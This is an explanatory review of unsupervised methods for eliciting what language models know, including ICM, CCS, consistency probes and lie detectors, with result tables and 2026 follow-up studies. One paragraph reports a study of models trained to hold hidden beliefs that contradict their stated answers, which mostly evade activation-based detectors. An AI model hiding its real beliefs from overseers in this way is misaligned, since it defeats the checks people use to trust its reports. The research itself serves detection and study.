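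$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) \;-\; \sum_{i,j} c_{ij},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to label $y_i$ after seeing the other labelled examples, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if labels $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues call the first part *mutual predictability*. The contradictions are simple ones: two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A.

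One of their examples has two pairs of opposite claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. There are 16 ways to label the four claims as true or false, but only four satisfy the logical rule that exactly one claim in each pair is true. Two of these four mix the values, for example by favouring honesty but also cheating, and a model trained on human text would have trouble predicting one of their labels from the other. Of the remaining two, the model gives a higher probability to the one that favours honesty and correct code, because of how people use the word "harmless". Logic therefore removes most of the labellings in this example, and the choice among the rest depends on human language.

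Checking every possible labelling would be hopeless for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the existing labels.
3. If this contradicts an earlier label, compare the consistent ways to label the two examples and keep the one with the best score.
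4. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If the score falls by $d$, accept it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor labellings. With the published settings, it accepts a 2-point drop in score 82% of the time at the start and 21% after a thousand steps.

The number of starting labels matters. With none, the model had too little information about the task and did little better than chance. When Wen and colleagues gave every example a random label, the search often got stuck. Eight labels were enough to start, and even when all eight were deliberately wrong, accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions fell only moderately, because the search can go back and change them.

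The table compares models trained on labels from ICM with models trained on other labels, and with CCS. The models are versions of Llama 3.1.

| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
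| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM did very well for a method without labels. It came within about one percentage point of the benchmark labels on three tasks and beat the human labels on Alpaca, which came from one annotator per example. CCS did far worse, even though Wen and colleagues reported its best layer and the better of its two readings.

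They also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between replies, then used those labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Overall, it scored about as well as an assistant trained from human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models did worse with these labels than with ICM's, probably because ICM's labels fit a concept the models already represent. But this also suggests that ICM's errors follow a pattern, which would make them hard to detect by looking for inconsistencies.

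### What the logical rule contributes

When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. On Alpaca, however, the search almost always gave every example the same label, since a model can easily predict a label that never changes. The addition networks collapsed in the same way. The rule that A and B can't each be better than the other prevents this collapse, because half of the comparisons must then be false.

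They concluded that mutual predictability was the main reason for the success. The scoring formula fits this conclusion because it gives contradictions very little weight. With their usual starting value of $\alpha = 50$, a contradiction lowers the score about as much as a 4% drop in the probability of one label. This may be why the search has to repair contradictions in a separate step.

People who tried to replicate the work disagree about this. In the comments on the LessWrong post *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, one wrote that consistency appears to be "a much larger factor". Another reported that methods like CCS did roughly as well as a probe-based version of ICM, at least in simple settings. If the second report is right, much of ICM's lead in the table may come from training the whole model on the labels, which CCS doesn't do.

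Mutual predictability, by its definition, can also score a false set of labels as highly as a true one if the false labels are consistent with one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares it with *joint coherence*, which predicts each label only from the labels before it and so measures the probability of the whole set. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to two labels both being "true" and a 10% probability to both being "false". Under joint coherence, the "true" pair is nine times as probable as the "false" pair. Mutual predictability gives both pairs the same top score, because each label can be predicted perfectly from the other. Labels seldom determine one another this completely.

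ICM also can't find a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. They counted that poem as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the pretrained model connects good poetry with the sun. One labelled pair might not have revealed this preference either, but a few dozen probably would have.

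### The state of the methods in 2026

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of these methods so far. It argues that earlier test sets made the problem too easy. Most of them had three properties that real questions often lack: no other feature was more prominent than truth, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had a clear answer that the model could give.

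Unequal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers can weaken the signal that CCS looks for. Suppose truth adds +1 to an activation when the answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". If nine out of ten answers are "Yes", the average is 0.8. Normalisation subtracts this average, leaving +0.2 for "Yes" and −1.8 for "No". The signal for the "Yes" questions, which are the majority, is then so weak that a little noise can reverse it.

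Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lacked each of the three properties and tried a range of methods on them, including methods that learn from labelled easy questions and then answer hard ones. Combining several predictors or mixing labelled easy questions with unsupervised training sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates CCS as an eigenvalue problem, the kind of calculation used to find principal components. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds measures of how robust CCS's answers are. Neither removes the basic ambiguity, because directions other than truth can still be consistent, however one searches for them.

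Lie detectors have similar limits. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and confirmed these beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities had worked on models prompted to lie, but were much less accurate on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy, and Cooney notes that using written reasoning to confirm the beliefs favoured this judge.

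Models may also lack consistent beliefs to find. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related stock market events, then calculated how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against them. If a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 60% chance that it won't, the gambler can sell it both bets for 60 cents each, pay out one dollar whatever happens, and keep 20 cents. The forecasts were substantially inconsistent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make the inconsistency ten times worse. Like CCS, this test needs no labels, but its goal is more modest. It can prove that some forecasts are wrong, but passing it doesn't show that they are right, since a model that was certain every share would rise could pass.

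### Separating truth from a consistent opinion

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that requiring a probe to obey more laws of probability would exclude some alternatives to truth but never isolate truth itself. Their example "true and commonly believed" is a weaker alternative than it seems, because neither an obscure truth nor its negation has this property. A probe for it would therefore break the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Another of their examples, "believed by most people", obeys that rule as long as everyone takes a side on every question.

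A consistency rule for "and" can distinguish truth from majority opinion. Suppose one person accepts two statements, another accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each statement, but only one person accepts both, so majority opinion breaks the rule even though each person obeys it. But logic can't exclude the opinion of a single consistent person. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such opinions because doing so helps them predict what different people will write.

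Someone who learned geography from an atlas printed in 1985 would say that Czechoslovakia exists, that Prague is its capital and that it borders the Soviet Union. These claims were all true at one time, so they are consistent with each other, and no further rule of logic could reveal the error.

The atlas could be the basis of a good test. Researchers would write yes-or-no questions about geography, half of which the atlas answers correctly, and check that the model can answer them all. They would then introduce the atlas's owner without stating any opinion on the questions, which avoids the word matching that complicated the experiment with Alice. Next, they would run a method such as CCS or ICM without labels, using the correct answers only for scoring. If the method found truth, it would agree with the facts on every question and with the atlas on half of them. If it found the owner's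 opinion, the scores would be reversed.

Researchers should then repeat the test, once without the character and once with a professor in place of the atlas owner. If a method tracks truth, its answers should stay the same. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) is a starting point because it measures how strongly knowledge probes depend on context.

Truth is easier to distinguish from an invented character's opinions than from the opinions of people in general, which may influence a model even when no prompt mentions them. Testing whether a method can make the harder distinction requires questions that people tend to get wrong and whose answers can be checked without relying on human judgement, such as by a measurement or a later event. The test on blog posts comes closest so far. Human readers guessed the blogger's gender correctly 60% of the time, while the model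 trained on ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time. The bloggers themselves supplied the correct answers, so ICM must have found something better than these readers' opinions. When Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements, it beat the methods they compared it with. But the correct answers to those questions are themselves human judgements, so a high score can't show whether ICM found truth or opinion.

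A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe has found. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt a condition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that an activation pattern represents something only if the system uses the pattern for its task. Researchers could check this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and giving the model a practical task, such as planning a train journey across today's borders. If the direction represents truth, the change should affect the route. If the change affects only the answers the model writes on behalf of the atlas owner, the probe has found that person's opinion.
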